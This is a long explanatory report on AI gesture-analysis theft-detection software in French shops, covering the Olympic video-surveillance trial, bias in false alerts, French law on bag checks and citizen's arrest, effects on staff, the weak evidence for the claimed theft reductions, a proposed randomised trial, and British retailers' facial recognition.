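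The trial produced little evidence about missed events. Measuring them would have required people to watch the same footage and note what the software missed. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for such checks on a sample of footage, but only some operators did any. It also wanted staff to stage events, such as abandoning a bag. A shop similarly can't tell from its alerts how many thefts the software missed.

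The committee found the software's operational value "limited but real". It led to very few interventions. SNCF made three during the Olympics and one during the Paralympics, while the police made one. At the Cannes Film Festival, the software generated 37,194 alerts, and none of the 25,639 that staff dealt with required anyone to go to the scene. A later weapon alert at the Cannes Christmas market led officers to a blunt imitation katana that someone had won at a fairground stall. Alerts did direct operators' attention to possible risks, and results improved as staff adjusted the settings. The committee found the software most useful where there were too few officers to watch an area but enough to respond to an alert.

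Both sides used this finding in the debate on shops. Midy's report *Améliorer la protection des commerçants grâce à l'usage d'outils numériques* (2026) mentions the software's limited value but stresses that heavy policing reduced that value and that the staff involved were broadly satisfied. Martin and colleagues wrote that the software was only marginally useful. The numbers fit Martin and colleagues' description better, but the trial was a poor test of what software can do in a place with few guards. The Sénat concluded in its 2025 review that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it.

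Some conditions in shops suit the software better than those in the Olympic trial. The software worked better in enclosed spaces and with low cameras, and shops avoid the rain and puddles that caused false alerts outdoors. A shop also has years to adjust its settings, whereas some Olympic trials lasted days.

Other differences could make errors more likely in a shop. None of the eight events in the trial required software to recognise a hand hiding a small product. The operators who received the alerts had training, and those at RATP checked doubtful cases in pairs, whereas a shopkeeper may get the clip while serving a customer. The trial did not test Veesion's model or its mobile alerts, so its error rates cannot be used to estimate those of a shop system. The Comité d'évaluation warned that the trial did not allow general conclusions about AI analysis of camera footage.

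### Which customers are more likely to trigger an alert?

Even if Veesion's algorithm ignores appearance, as Koenig says, it can still send more false alarms about some customers because they handle goods differently. Veesion's list of gestures includes putting products in a pushchair, which a parent with no free hand may do on every visit. A wheelchair user may carry shopping on their lap, close to the body. People who shop with a rucksack instead of a trolley also make the listed gestures more often.

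A model trained on the ordinary movements of a shop's customers may also give high anomaly scores to people with a tremor, a prosthesis or a walking frame, because its training data will include few examples of them. The Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, warned in her contribution to the Olympic evaluation that software might classify equipment that disabled people need as forbidden objects. Both problems are plausible, but neither she nor the committee reported a measured difference in error rates between disabled and other people.

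The trial produced some direct evidence of unequal errors. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects. It could also miss a bag's owner if their clothes were close in colour to the floor or wall. In Cannes, pushchairs and shoulder-bag straps triggered weapon alerts. These errors came from different software doing different tasks, but they show that clothing and belongings can affect a system that does not try to identify anyone.

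The committee found no discriminatory use of the software. It based this largely on how operators had chosen stations and cameras, and did not compare error rates between groups. It warned that placement could create bias, for example if police used the software on only one stand of a stadium to target a younger or poorer crowd. A shop could do something similar by running it only in the aisles with cheap alcohol or baby milk. Placement can also matter when nobody intends to target anyone, since the best model's accuracy in the RetailS test varied by almost 13 points between cameras.

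Staff then add their own judgment. A guard who suspects young men may read an ambiguous gesture as theft when a young man makes it and as carelessness when another customer does. The Défenseure des droits also questioned how free staff are to disagree with an alert. If the guard's verdict goes back to the supplier as a label, it may influence later versions of the software. Biased verdicts may also raise the share of alerts that the shop calls relevant, which could make the product look more accurate.

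According to Midy's record of the debate, Jean-François Coulomme, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, told the law committee that algorithmic surveillance targets the poorest, racialised people and the homeless wherever it is used. The Olympic findings support part of his concern about homeless people but contain no evidence about race. There appear to be no public figures on alerts in French shops by ethnicity, disability or age.

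Research datasets are a poor substitute. The PoseLift paper reviews one with 900 staged videos in which only boys act as thieves. A model trained on it would have no examples of women hiding goods or shopping without hiding anything.

*Shopformer* argues that analysing body joints instead of video lowers the chance that social biases affect the results. This does not help customers who move unusually. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* makes a similar case for its anonymised data but does not compare error rates between groups. Other researchers would struggle to make that comparison because the published data leave out the customers' appearance.

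## What does an alert mean for shoppers and shop workers?

An alert gives staff a reason to look at a customer, but no new legal power. French rules on theft and private security determine what staff may do next, and those rules are the same whether they saw the gesture themselves or learned of it from software. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026), Midy said in the debate on 2 February that the idea was for shopkeepers to notice the behaviour in time to prevent the theft, not to throw themselves on a thief.

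### Watching, asking and holding

Any shop worker may watch a customer, stand nearby or ask a question. A cashier who has seen a clip of a customer putting cheese in their coat can ask whether there is anything else to pay for. The customer doesn't have to answer, but the question gives them a chance to pay without much embarrassment, whether they forgot about the cheese or meant to steal it.

Service-Public's *Palpation and search of persons, control of personal effects*, official guidance last verified in August 2026, states that licensed security guards may inspect a bag visually but need the owner's consent to search it. If the owner refuses, the guard can call the police. An older government answer published by the Assemblée nationale applies the same rule when an anti-theft alarm sounds at a shop exit. Such an alarm usually means that a tagged product has reached the door, whereas a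 gesture alert may concern a customer who is still shopping.

Guilhot, Courtois and Saigot (2026) are stricter about visual inspection. In *Le pouvoir des agents de sécurité des bailleurs sociaux*, a guide for the French human rights league, they write that guards need consent even to look. The guide covers guards in social housing, though it cites the general law on private security. The disagreement makes little difference in practice, because a guard who may not touch the bag needs the customer to open it.

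The guidance gives this power to inspect to guards, not to cashiers or managers. Cashiers and managers can ask to see a bag, as anyone can, but the customer can refuse. In a shop without a guard, like Gharbi's pharmacy, the person who receives the alert has less power to check it than a supermarket guard.

Guards and other staff have the same basic power to hold a thief. Under Article 73 of the code of criminal procedure, translated in French Business Law's *Article 73*, any person may apprehend the perpetrator of a "flagrant" offence that carries a prison sentence, as theft does, and take them to the nearest judicial police officer. The Assemblée nationale's *Cadre légal des arrestations lors de manifestations*, a 2022 justice ministry answer about arrests at demonstrations, explains the term. An offence is flagrant while someone is committing it or has just committed it, and also if, very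 soon afterwards, the suspect has objects or shows traces that suggest involvement. The ministry added that a citizen may use coercion to hold the suspect.

The private security code of ethics, reproduced by Lexing, also forbids guards to use any violence, "même légères" (even slight), except in self-defence. A guard who holds someone must inform the police without delay. Together with Article 73, these rules seem to let a guard prevent a thief from leaving but not strike or punish them, a distinction that is hard to maintain when someone is struggling to get out of the door.

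Consumer advice does not fully match these texts. UFC-Que Choisir's *Un agent de sécurité peut-il me fouiller à la sortie d’un magasin ?* (2018), from a local branch of the consumer association, tells readers that a guard may hold a customer who refuses to open a bag and ask them to wait for the police. The code of ethics tells guards to call the police when a customer refuses a lawful check and they cannot settle the matter amicably. But Article 73 requires a flagrant offence, and refusing to open a bag is not in itself theft. To hold the customer, a guard therefore needs some other sign of theft, such as having seen them take unpaid goods out of the shop.

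Private guards also have no right to check a customer's identity or carry out a body search. Guilhot and colleagues warn that someone who imposes an identity check without authority risks three years in prison and a €45,000 fine for usurping a public function. In *Chambre criminelle — 26 juin 2024* (2024), the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld convictions for the same kind of offence against people who had taken part in the work of gendarmes. It held that private individuals can't use Article 73 when an officer is able to make the arrest, unless the officer asks for their help. Shop staff should therefore leave the arrest to the police once they arrive, unless asked to help.

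### Before and after the till

The manager received the alert about the customer in Bordeaux while the customer could still pay for the cheese. French law also punishes attempted theft, but putting a hand into a coat doesn't prove that a customer intends to leave without paying. A guard who held her in the dairy aisle would have had weak grounds. The grounds would have been much stronger if she had walked past the till with the cheese still in her coat, because the theft would have just happened and she would still have had the product on her.

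Waiting gives staff better evidence but reduces their chance of preventing the theft, which is the advantage of a live alert. A shopkeeper who mainly wants the goods back will speak to the customer early, as Midy recommends. This means questioning more innocent people, though only mildly. A shop that waits until customers have passed the till will stop fewer innocent people, but each mistake is more serious because it amounts to a public accusation at the exit.

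Waiting also works only if someone keeps watching the customer. Suppose she changes her mind and leaves the cheese on a shelf of biscuits without any employee seeing her, pays for her other shopping and walks out. The clip shows her putting the cheese in her coat and the till has no record of it, so a guard who relies on these two facts will wrongly accuse her of theft.

### What a person can correct

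Supporters of the Midy bill rely on human review as a safeguard. Levavasseur told the Assemblée nationale that the bill excluded automated decisions and required permanent human supervision. The protection depends on whether the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the software.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion more than the evidence warrants. In a shop, a guard may interpret an ambiguous movement as theft because the software flagged it, or may overlook a theft in plain view because no alert arrived. The alert encourages the first error because the clip comes with a caption about a suspicious gesture, so the reviewer is already suspicious and looks for signs of theft, often while serving someone else.

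The invented shop in the discussion of false alarms had 28 alerts, 8 about thieves and 20 about innocent customers. If the reviewer recognises all 8 thefts and dismisses 15 of the false alarms, staff pursue 13 people, 5 of whom (38%) are innocent. If the software performs identically but the reviewer trusts it more and dismisses only 5 false alarms, staff pursue 23 people, 15 of whom (65%) are innocent.

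Frequent false alarms can also have the opposite effect, because staff who have opened twenty useless clips may ignore the next one. Lopes's remark in Farrant about concealment suggests that staff take some alerts more seriously than others. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it means that innocent gestures resembling concealment attract the most scrutiny.

A reviewer can often see from the clip that an alert was a mistake because the object was a phone, the bag was the shop's own basket or the person was an employee filling a shelf. Other mistakes are harder to correct because they depend on events outside the 8 to 20 seconds that the software selected. For example, a customer may take a bottle of water from another shop out of her bag, and the clip may show only her putting it back. To clear her, someone would have to check the earlier footage. An ordinary recording system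 makes this possible, but a shopkeeper working alone may not have the time.

*Amendement n°CL18*, proposed by Rancoule, Baubry and other National Rally deputies, would have had trained guards with a special accreditation make a first check of alerts and pass confirmed ones to the police immediately. The amendment failed. Training might have reduced automation bias, but immediate referral to the police is a poor fit for alerts raised before the shopper reaches the till, when even a correctly identified gesture may not be theft.

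### When the suspicion is wrong

Most people who trigger a false alarm probably never find out. The customers who put phones in their pockets in Freby's supermarket had no obvious way of knowing that the manager had received a clip of them. If staff only watch a customer for a few minutes, the harm is slight, though it may not feel slight to someone whom guards already follow around shops. Customers who don't know about an alert are unlikely to complain, so a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that few people are wrongly suspected.

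The harm grows with each step, from a question in the aisle to a request to open a bag to a wait for the police. Élisa Martin asked her fellow deputies to imagine the trouble a false positive could cause between a shopkeeper and customers. Small shops have a strong reason to be careful, since many of their customers are neighbours who come several times a week and can go elsewhere.

A wrongful suspicion can also outlast the visit. A facial-recognition system can repeat a wrong match whenever the person returns. Gesture-analysis software starts afresh on each visit, but the guard may remember the customer's face. The Ecologist deputy Sandra Regol told the Assembly that some suppliers, which she did not name, advise shops to keep old footage because thieves are often regular customers and staff can catch them next time. She also said that companies use such clips in sales demonstrations. Midy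 interrupted her remarks about stored footage to say that the law forbids it, but did not address what suppliers do in practice.

### People who work in front of the cameras

A full-time employee on the shop floor spends about 35 hours a week in front of the cameras, compared with one hour for a customer who shops for half an hour twice a week. Employees also handle goods constantly, and some of their normal tasks resemble the gestures on Veesion's list, such as opening packaging, removing a security tag or gathering several loose items. The software could therefore send many alerts about staff unless the shop or supplier adjusts it to ignore them.

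Some of those alerts may be intentional, since Koenig has mentioned employee theft as a second target. A clip could also show something other than theft, such as a cashier eating behind the counter or two colleagues talking. The manager who receives it usually decides on shifts and discipline, and an employee can't avoid the system by going to another store, as a shopper could.

French rules limit how employers can search workers they suspect of theft. According to Service-Public, an employer looking for stolen goods must notify employees in advance and get their consent before searching their belongings. Someone else, such as a staff representative, may have to be present. If an employee refuses, the employer can ask a judicial police officer to do the search. The employer can open a locker only in the cases set out in the company's internal rules and after informing the employee.

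Shop workers can nevertheless lose their jobs over surveillance footage. Boero (2026), in *Filmé par les caméras de son magasin, ce vendeur licencié pour vol*, reported that on 14 October 2026 the Paris court of appeal upheld the dismissal of an optician's salesman for gross misconduct. His employer had accused him of theft based on the shop's footage. He argued that the images were unlawful, but the court accepted them as evidence, calling them "strictement indispensables" (strictly indispensable).

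The wording suggests that the court weighed the employer's need to prove the theft against the employee's objections. A shop that dismissed someone after a gesture alert could try the same argument about its recording. The employee could also respond that the CNIL considers the analysis itself unlawful. The reported ruling concerns shop footage and doesn't settle whether a court would treat footage singled out by software the same way.

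Alerts also create work for staff and sometimes put them in danger. Jean-François Coulomme described a shopkeeper who gets a phone alert about a strange customer in aisle three. He asked whether deputies expected the shopkeeper to take the place of the police or a security guard, and said that doing so would be a reckless risk. Midy answered that staff need only make sure the customer pays. That is good advice when the customer is calm and the shop is quiet, but it doesn't tell a cashier what to do when the customer walks out without paying. The safest response is often to let the person go and keep the recording.

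Employees may be put in a difficult position if the shop expects a response to each alert. Before the software, nobody could say whether a cashier had noticed a theft. A phone notification shows that a warning arrived, and a manager could blame the cashier who did nothing. Shops can avoid this by writing down who responds to alerts and telling staff that they never have to confront anyone.

Farrant reports that many shopkeepers argue the software is a support tool that protects their livelihood, and Levavasseur told the Assembly that repeated thefts exhaust staff and can lead a shop to close. An early alert can also make an encounter safer, because a friendly question beside the shelves is less likely to lead to a fight than a chase at the exit. Whether staff gain or lose from the software therefore depends a good deal on the instructions they receive with it.

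### Is it "like a camera, after all"?

Critics would object to monitoring everyone even if the software made no mistakes. Cyrielle Chatelain, who leads the Ecologist group, described it as surveillance of people's most everyday activities, such as shopping or going to the hairdresser. Julien Brugerolles, another opponent of the bill, argued that automatic detection changes the nature of existing cameras rather than simply improving them.

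A 65-year-old shopper named Loan, quoted in Farrant, took the opposite view: "It's like a camera, after all." Thibault David, Veesion's chief executive, says the software complies with the GDPR and does not perform biometric analysis. Midy added that people cannot avoid the public street but can choose not to enter a shop, and that customers who see the camera notice can go to another shop.

Loan is right that the same camera films the same customer with or without the software. But the software examines every gesture in view, whereas most customers used to pass through without anybody noticing them. Midy presents this as the reason to buy the software, and Chatelain objects to it for the same reason. Loan's acceptance also depended on the use being limited and the images not being shared. A clip sent to a group of employees on a messaging app may not meet the second condition.

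Shoppers in central Paris can avoid the software by going to another shop, but this is much harder in a village with one supermarket or for someone who needs the nearest pharmacy. It also gets harder as more shops install the software.

Critics also object to where the practice could lead. La Quadrature du Net denounces a "stratégie des petits pas" (strategy of small steps) that gradually makes algorithmic video surveillance part of daily life and prevents a real public debate. Its example is the software used in public spaces, which Parliament allowed in 2023 as an experiment ahead of the Olympics and later extended to 2027. The RIPOST law now extends it to 2030 and lets the authorities use it around certain buildings for three months at a time, renewable while the threat lasts, whereas the earlier rules covered particular events. Coulomme made the same argument about shops, saying that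 the Midy bill would install surveillance in homeopathic doses.

Florent Boudié, who chairs the law committee, replied that an experiment shows whether a technology works and whether its users follow the rules. That is a fair answer if Parliament is willing to stop when the trial ends, but some of the arguments for the bill suggest that stopping would be hard. Levavasseur treated one experiment as a reason for the next, saying it would be paradoxical to accept the technology for the Olympics and refuse it to shopkeepers. When Boudié proposed limiting the trial to certain areas, Midy objected that he would not know how to tell shopkeepers in his own *département* to stop using the software while those in the neighbouring one carried on.

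Critics also expect the software to be used for new purposes. Martin asked what would happen to freedom of expression once companies train such software to detect political placards, or which church a person enters. Nobody in the debate proposed those uses, but Julien Rancoule of the National Rally proposed extending the shop experiment to detect assaults and medical emergencies. He argued that existing software could detect them and that the change required only a small addition to the text. The deputies rejected his amendment by 75 votes to 21.

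The vote shows that Parliament can refuse an expansion, but Midy opposed this one mainly for practical reasons. He agreed that shopkeepers wanted the protection. But he said that an alert on the shop's own screen would be little use during a robbery, and that linking it to the police or a security company would make the trial too complex for the time available. A longer trial or a better connection to the police would remove those objections.

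## Does it reduce theft?

Gesture-analysis software may well reduce theft, but the evidence in the French debate does not establish by how much. Midy (2026) told the law committee in *Sur la proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* that the software cuts theft by 20% to 50%. That range comes largely from companies that sell such software and from a retail trade body, and Midy did not explain how it was calculated. Shopkeepers who use the software also report large savings, but they compare one year with another, and losses can fall for many other reasons.

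### How much do shops lose?

Deputies have dated the figure of 42,000 recorded shoplifting offences to both 2022 and 2024, but 2022 is almost certainly right. *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la sécurité des commerçants* (Daubié and Lingemann, 2024) gives it as the interior ministry's total for 2022, an increase of more than 14%. The deputies filed the bill in October 2024, before a full-year total for 2024 could exist. In the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 2 février 2026* (2026), the junior interior minister, Marie-Pierre Vedrenne, still mentioned the figure alongside a survey about 2024.

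*Shoplifting*, an overview of anti-theft technology by the consultancy IntoTheMinds, gives only 26,829 police reports for 2022, up from 23,377 in 2021. The growth rate is almost the same, so the lower figure may cover the police but not the gendarmes, who work mainly in rural areas and small towns.

Both counts leave out the many thefts that shopkeepers never report. The interior ministry's statistics service, the SSMSI, warns of the same gap in recorded crime generally. The deputy Paul Molac told the law committee that shopkeepers usually just take the goods back and go to the gendarmes only if the thief returns. A rise in recorded offences can therefore mean that there were more thefts or that shopkeepers reported a larger share of them.

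Newer official figures on theft are of little help because they don't measure losses from shops. The Connexion's *Crime in France in 2025* reports a 2% rise in non-violent theft against individuals. Katiana Levavasseur cited more than 622,000 of these thefts when she spoke for the Midy bill, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du lundi 2 février 2026* (2026).

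Trade estimates measure the value lost instead of the number of offences. They usually start from total stock loss and divide it among its causes, but the division is uncertain. An IntoTheMinds article puts French stock loss at €4.4 billion in 2013, down from €5.3 billion the year before. It attributes 16.8% of the 2013 losses to administrative errors and 8% to suppliers, which leaves about €3.3 billion for theft by customers and staff. The article does not explain how these shares were calculated. *Inside America's Shoplifting Lab* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a summary of a report in the magazine *Slate*, describes American stock-loss figures as hazy too.

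In 2013, French retailers spent €1.97 billion on prevention, or 0.49% of their revenue, which implies total revenue of about €400 billion. By that estimate, stock loss was about 1.1% of sales, and theft of all kinds was at most about 0.8%. Self-checkouts and high inflation have arrived since 2013, so theft may now be a larger share of sales.

### Does theft cost twice the margin?

The bill's explanatory statement also contains Midy's comparison of theft at up to 4% of sales with an average margin of 2%, but gives no source for either figure. *Amendement n° 844* (Midy, Marion and colleagues, 2026) repeated both figures in July 2026, again without a source.

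The 4% loss is an upper bound and the 2% margin is an average, so they do not describe the same shop. Midy was more careful in the full Assembly, where he put theft at 1% to 4% of sales. But Élisabeth de Maistre, a conservative deputy, said in committee that a 4% loss was twice the margin and therefore threatened the survival of many shops. The trade's figure for total losses, €7 billion, which she also cited, suggests a lower average. It is about 1.7% of the revenue implied for 2013, and a smaller share of today's revenue if sales have grown since.

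The comparison is also misleading because net margin is calculated after theft losses, so a shop with a 2% margin has made that profit after covering the cost of stolen goods. Trade figures may value missing goods at the shelf price, which is more than the shop paid for them.

Theft below 4% of sales can still matter. Suppose a shop makes a profit of €20,000 on sales of €1 million, and thieves take goods that cost it €10,000. Halving theft would add €5,000, raising its profit by a quarter. If the stolen goods had cost it €40,000, halving theft would double its profit.

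The loss in the bill's own example is much smaller. Someone who steals €20 of goods four times a week costs a shop €4,160 a year. That is 4% of sales only if the shop sells €104,000 a year, which is very little for a food shop. If the shop sells €1 million a year, it is 0.4%.

### What users say they save

The supermarket owner Arul Judson told Euronews that he lost nearly €60,000 in his first year, before he had the software, and that his losses have since fallen by roughly half. A reduction of about €30,000 a year would be ten times the price of a subscription. But Farrant does not report how Judson measured the losses, how much time passed or what else he changed. Losses may also be unusually high in a first year, because a new owner is still learning which products disappear and which deliveries arrive short.

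Veesion's 2022 figures work out at about 50 alerts per shop a month, or 600 a year. If Judson's shop received that many and every one prevented a theft, the average theft would have to be worth €50 to account for his saving. His supermarket may receive far more alerts than average. If it doesn't, much of the fall in his losses must come from thieves who stopped trying, or from causes unrelated to the software.

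Latifa Gharbi estimates a more modest saving of €4,000 a year for her pharmacy, where the software costs €2,400 a year. Her net gain is €1,600 if that estimate doesn't already subtract the fee, but if it does, the software must prevent €6,400 of losses. Doing without a security guard saves her more only if she would otherwise have hired one.

Whether the software pays for itself at Gharbi's price depends heavily on how much a shop was losing. The table subtracts the €2,400 yearly fee from the savings but doesn't count the time staff spend on alerts.

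| Yearly theft before the software | Result if theft falls by 20% | Result if theft falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| €4,160, the bill's example | Loss of €1,568 | Loss of €320 |
| €12,000 | Breaks even | Gain of €3,600 |
| €60,000, Judson's first-year losses if all were theft | Gain of €9,600 | Gain of €27,600 |

The shop in the bill's example would therefore lose money on the software even if the software halved theft. Midy reached a more favourable conclusion partly because he put the price at about €20 a month, a tenth of what Gharbi pays. He did not explain the figure, which may have been the price per camera or that of a cheaper product. Some opponents overestimated the cost. The centrist deputy Philippe Latombe said that the technology costs a fortune and that only large retailers and shopping centres could afford it, but Gharbi's pharmacy already has it.

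### Where "20% to 50%" comes from

Midy told the law committee that the range reflected the experience of the 2,000 to 3,000 French shops that already used the software. Cyrielle Chatelain asked which shopkeepers were in the sample and what method was used to produce the numbers. He replied that he could give only a range based on the figures he had heard in hearings, and he promised to look for details of the method.

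Chatelain then asked whether the numbers came from Veesion, which publishes case studies of its customers on its website. Midy attributed them to Perifem, several of the companies he had heard from, and the available scientific data, which he did not name. All the companies at his round table sell video analysis, and Perifem represents retailers. Five days later, he repeated the range in his opening speech to the full Assembly, again without explaining how it was measured.

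Other versions soon circulated. De Maistre told the committee that the reduction was 30% to 50%, and later that Germany and the Netherlands had seen 30% less theft in areas with similar tools. She cited no study for either claim. IntoTheMinds attributes the 20% to 50% to "a 2026 study" and gives the bill's figures of 4% and 2% in the next sentence, so the "study" is probably Midy's statement to Parliament. The same article mentions promised reductions of up to 60% from AI systems without naming a source, and the wording suggests a sales claim.

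Midy also said that countries where the technology has been legal for years have detailed data showing a larger effect, but that he left this data out because those countries often allow facial recognition or other biometric tools. He pointed to shopkeepers in Britain and the United States who are happy to pay their subscriptions every month. This is evidence that customers value the product. However, they probably judge it by comparing their losses before and after installing it, and the group excludes disappointed customers, who have stopped paying. The share of shops that renew after one or two years would be more informative.

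The sceptics' evidence was not much better. Julien Brugerolles told the Assembly that no public or scientific documentation showed that the technology works, but he did not describe any search for it. Latombe said that companies had tested connected shops in Paris, partly to fight theft, and had given up because there were too many false alarms, but he did not name the shops or the companies. The CNIL's view carries more weight because it has investigated Veesion. In a passage that Chatelain read out, the CNIL found insufficient evidence that the benefit to shopkeepers outweighed the drawbacks of many false alarms, which does not rule out a benefit.

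Élisa Martin cited research on ordinary cameras. A 2020 report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found no overall correlation in its sample between public cameras and the level of street crime or the share of cases solved. According to Martin, a 2021 study from the Grenoble area, done for the research centre of the gendarmerie officers' school, found that cameras did little to prevent crime.

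These findings are a weak guide to shops. Towns may install cameras where crime is already high, so a simple correlation can hide a benefit. Street cameras also often record without anyone watching, a problem that live alerts are meant to solve. Still, the research gives a reason not to assume that more surveillance means less crime.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Shopkeepers like Judson know their shops well and have no obvious reason to exaggerate, but their comparisons can be wrong because several things tend to change around the time a shop buys the software.

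A shop's losses can fall by luck after it installs detection software. Suppose a shop loses €40,000 in an average year, but between €25,000 and €60,000 in any given year. Its owner is most likely to look for a solution after a €60,000 year. If losses then return to their average, they fall by a third even if the software does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects the apparent results of any product that people buy when things are going badly.

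Stock loss also has causes that cameras can't correct. If a quarter of a shop's missing goods are errors in deliveries and records, as in the 2013 estimate, more careful counting can reduce the total without preventing any theft. An owner who buys software because of worries about theft may also start counting more carefully, or move expensive bottles closer to the till. IntoTheMinds reports that one in five British customers admits to regularly stealing at self-checkouts, so a shop that also removes its self-checkouts may see losses fall sharply.

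Staff pay more attention when a system is new. They check every clip, walk through the aisles more often and talk to each other about theft. Some of this would reduce theft even without the software, and the extra attention may fade after a few months. A supplier that collects success stories shortly after installation will therefore record the best results.

Midy's claim is about the number of thefts, which is a particularly poor measure. Before a shop installs the software, it knows only about the few thefts its staff noticed. Afterwards, it counts those that trigger an alert, so the recorded number could rise while real theft falls. The value of missing goods is more reliable, although it also rises with prices. Annual food inflation in France reached 15.9% in March 2023, so a shop could lose the same amount of food as the year before and report a larger loss.

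Some of these errors make the software look less effective than it is. If theft is rising across the country, a shop whose losses stay level may have benefited a great deal, but a simple before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

Thieves may also go elsewhere. Hervé Saulignac argued in committee that a notice about the software would send them to shops without it, hurting small shopkeepers who could not afford a subscription. Julien Rancoule, who supports the software, made a similar assumption when he opposed a requirement to make cameras visible, saying that thieves would move out of view. If they are right, a shop can see less theft while the town as a whole has as much as before. But some thefts are impulsive, and a person who gives up one of those may not look for another shop. Martin told the Assembly, without giving a source, that 80% of shoplifting is opportunistic. If she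 is right, displacement should be limited.

### A trial that would answer the question

A fair test needs shops that want the software and will accept a randomly assigned start date. Researchers would pair shops of similar size, type and past losses, then draw lots to decide which shop in each pair starts immediately and which starts a year later. Because both wanted the software, and both may have just had a bad year, regression to the mean would affect them equally. Inflation and any national rise in theft would also affect both.

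The main measure should be the cost of missing goods as a share of sales, after subtracting recorded waste and damage. Researchers would choose it before the trial starts, so that nobody could pick the most flattering number later. A full inventory at the start and every three months would show whether any effect lasts beyond the launch. Monthly counts of a few frequently stolen products, such as spirits or razor blades, would add detail. The people counting should not know which shops have the software. Shops would also have to record changes to guards, tags and self-checkouts.

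Researchers should keep every shop in its original group, even if it switches the software off because of false alarms. Leaving those shops out would repeat the problem with customer testimonials, which come only from customers who kept the software.

The number of shops depends on how small an effect the trial has to detect. With two equal groups, a common approximation for the number in each is

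*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*e*)²

where *s* is how much losses vary between shops for other reasons and *e* is the reduction in losses. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of finding one that does not exist. Suppose *s* is 40% of average losses. Detecting a 20% fall in stock loss would then take 63 shops in each group.

But the software is supposed to reduce theft, which is only part of stock loss. If theft accounts for half of the missing goods, a 20% fall in theft reduces the total by only 10%, and a trial would need 251 shops in each group to detect it. To detect a 50% fall in theft, it would need only 41 per group. Under these assumptions, around 500 shops in total would be enough to test the whole of Midy's range, and he says France has 300,000. Pairing similar shops could further reduce the number needed.

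A third group of stores could give staff the same training and time to watch for theft, but no software. If these stores did as well as those with alerts, the extra attention would explain the benefit. Jordan Guitton, a National Rally deputy, told the committee that no report can measure precisely how far cameras deter people. This trial could measure deterrence as part of the total effect, because goods that deterred thieves leave on the shelf are still there at the inventory.

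To find out whether thieves move to other shops, researchers would also have to assign towns at random. In some towns no shop would have the software, and in the others half of the participating shops would. If shops without the software lost more in the second group of towns, thieves would probably have moved to them from nearby shops that had it. Philippe Gosselin, a conservative deputy, suggested limiting the French experiment to certain *départements*, which would have allowed this kind of comparison if they had been chosen at random.

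The experiment in the July amendment would have ended with an evaluation report, but Midy and colleagues did not require a comparison group or inventories. A randomised trial in France would need a law first if the CNIL is right that the software is illegal without one. Suppliers could run a trial sooner in Britain or the United States, where Midy says the technology is legal, by drawing lots among their next few hundred customers and publishing the inventories a year later.

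## Could shops cut theft in less intrusive ways?

Even if a trial showed that gesture-analysis software reduces theft, a shop might not need it if tagging expensive bottles prevented as many thefts without analysing every customer's movements. This matters because data protection law requires such software to be necessary and proportionate. ActuIA reported that in July 2025 the CNIL decided that some tobacconists' age-estimation cameras did not meet these requirements. The cameras give only an estimate, and a tobacconist who doubts a customer's age can ask for an identity card.

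The table compares what each measure records. The costs of the software are those that Gharbi and Freby reported.

| Measure | What it records | About whom | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | A template of each face, for comparison with a list of suspects | Everyone who enters | Not in the retailers' announcements |
| Gesture-analysis software | Movements and products, with clips of flagged gestures | Everyone in view | €200 to €250 a month |
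| Checkout cameras | How customers scan and pack products | Customers at self-checkouts | Not in the retailer's announcement |
| Guards | Only what they remember or write down | The people they watch | Wages |
| Security tags | Whether a tagged product passes the door | Nobody | Tags, gates and staff time |
| Locked cabinets and layout | Nothing | Nobody | Fittings, staff time and some lost sales |

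### Facial recognition in British shops

British retailers have gone further than French ones by using software that recognises people. The main supplier is Facewatch, whose customers include B&M, Home Bargains and Sports Direct. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how Facewatch's system works, based partly on a complaint that the campaign group Big Brother Watch made to Britain's data protection regulator in 2022.

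Suppose a shop worker believes a man has stolen a bottle of gin. She uploads his picture from the shop's camera with the date and a short account of what happened. The software converts his face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its geometry, and adds it to a watchlist. When he next walks in, a camera at the door films him and the software compares his face with the templates on the watchlist. If two algorithms in turn find a match and a human reviewer agrees, staff get an alert.

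The worker can add him to the list on reasonable suspicion, without a police report or conviction. According to the 2022 complaint, Facewatch shared entries with other subscribers within eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. One entry could therefore get a Londoner flagged in shops across about 200 square miles. Nobody tells him that he is on the list, so he may find out only when someone asks him to leave a shop.

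Gesture alerts respond to what a customer has just done, while facial recognition matches people to a watchlist because of something staff believe they did on an earlier visit, perhaps in another shop. It can warn staff before a known thief reaches the shelves, but it can't detect a first theft. It might have helped Freby with the man who put false barcodes on eleven bottles, but only once Freby knew who he was.

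Facial recognition is not obviously more intrusive than gesture analysis for an honest customer who is not on the watchlist. Sainsbury's says the system deletes her image immediately, while gesture-analysis software may send staff a clip of her every time she puts a phone in her bag. If a shop used both, a false gesture alert could put her on the watchlist, and she would then face suspicion in other shops too.

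### What Sainsbury's figures measure

Sainsbury's, Britain's second-largest supermarket chain, began testing Facewatch in two stores in September 2025. In January 2026, Sainsbury's reported in *We must put safety first in our stores* that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour had fallen by 46% and that 92% of offenders had not returned. According to Retail Insight Network, the chain had the system in 40 stores by April and in more than 55 by the summer, and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas. That would bring the total to about 200.

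Sainsbury's April announcement, *Putting safety first* (2026), reports that more than 90% of banned offenders do not return. That figure does not measure the fall in theft. Some people would stay away after a ban even without cameras. If a store bans 100 people and 90 stay away, but 70 would have done so anyway, the system accounts for only 20. Sainsbury's gives no equivalent figure for stores without facial recognition. Those who stay away may also steal elsewhere, and the system may count a returning thief it fails to recognise as someone who stayed away.

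The 46% reduction is closer to what a shopkeeper wants to know, but it combines theft with aggression and comes from only two stores. If incidents vary between shops as much as stock loss does in the trial outlined earlier, researchers would need about 12 shops in each group to reliably detect even a fall that large.

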